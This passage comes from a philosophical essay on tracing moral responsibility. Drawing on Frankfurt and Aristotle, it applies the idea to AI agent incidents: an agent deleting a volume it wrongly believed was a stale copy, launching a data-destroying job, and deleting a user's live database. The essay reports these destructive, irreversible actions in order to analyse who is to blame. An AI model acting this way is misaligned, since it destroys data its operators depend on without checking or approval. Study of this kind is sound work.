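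### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Once harm is unavoidable, nobody can blame the agent for failing to prevent it after that point, but the agent or a person may still be responsible for an earlier choice that led to it. Philosophers call this tracing. For example, someone who throws a stone is responsible for where it lands because they threw it.

Tracing harm to an earlier choice requires that a safe outcome was still possible at the time of the choice, and that the choice helped to rule it out. Frankfurt's panicked man shows why an earlier fault is not enough. He had already decided on the action, but when he acted, he did so because of the threat, and his decision played no part. In the second row of the table for run D, the agent had carelessly written a wrong note, but the erasure destroyed the data, so it would be a mistake to trace the loss to the note.

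The chooser must also have known about the risk or have been at fault for not knowing. Aristotle points out that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the drunk man could have stayed sober and so caused his own ignorance. They also punished people who did not know points of law that they should have known and could easily have learned. More generally, he holds people responsible for ignorance due to carelessness, since they could have taken care.

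An investigator can treat what was in an AI agent's context as what the agent knew, and what a permitted check would have returned as what it could have learned. In run A, the agent believed at step 3 that the volume was a stale copy. One query before step 1 would have shown when the database last wrote to the volume, so responsibility for the deletion traces back to the unchecked note. The belief would have been a good excuse if the agent had had no way to test it.

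In run B, the answer depends on the job's documentation. If the agent had read a warning that the job often destroys data, it launched the job knowing the risk. If the documentation included the warning but the agent did not check, the agent was careless. If the job had a defect that nobody had discovered, the cause does not trace back to the agent, and the investigator should ask what the job's supplier had tested.

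Whether a language model can be morally responsible for anything is disputed, but tracing is useful without settling that, because the earlier choice was often a person's. Grigorev allowed his agent to run the command that deleted his live database, so the inquiry must establish what he could have learned about the command's targets beforehand. At PocketOS, someone issued an access token with far broader permissions than the task required, and the inquiry would include whether that person knew what the token allowed.

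One objection to tracing is that people rarely foresee the particular harm that follows from a choice. If tracing requires such foresight, it will seldom apply, but if a vague awareness of danger is enough, everyone who gives an agent access to storage becomes responsible for whatever it deletes. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether the chooser could have foreseen harm of that general kind, and how likely it was, though difficult cases would still require judgement.

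Luck raises another difficulty. In run B, the data survives one launch in ten, so two agents could launch the same job with the same information and only one would lose the data. Tracing seems to make that agent responsible for more, although both made the same choice. One answer is that they are equally at fault for the launch, but only one is also responsible for a loss. To compare the agents themselves, an investigator should compare the launches and ignore the outcomes.

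The hardest objection is that the earlier choice has causes too. Aristotle considers the reply that a careless man may be the kind of man who does not take care, and answers that such people made themselves careless by living that way. Another objection he considers is that nobody controls what appears good to him. Aristotle answers that a man who is somehow responsible for his own state of mind is also somehow responsible for how things appear to him. If people are not responsible for their states of mind, then nobody is responsible for doing wrong, and virtue is no more voluntary than vice.

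That answer does not carry over easily to a language model, because its developer trained its tendencies into it before it acted for any user. If run B's agent launches a dangerous storage job in one run in nine, the tendency came from that training, not from the agent's own earlier carelessness. Responsibility then traces back to the developer and anyone who deployed the agent, and it depends on what they knew. If tests before release had shown the tendency, they would have to explain why they let the agent run such jobs without approval.
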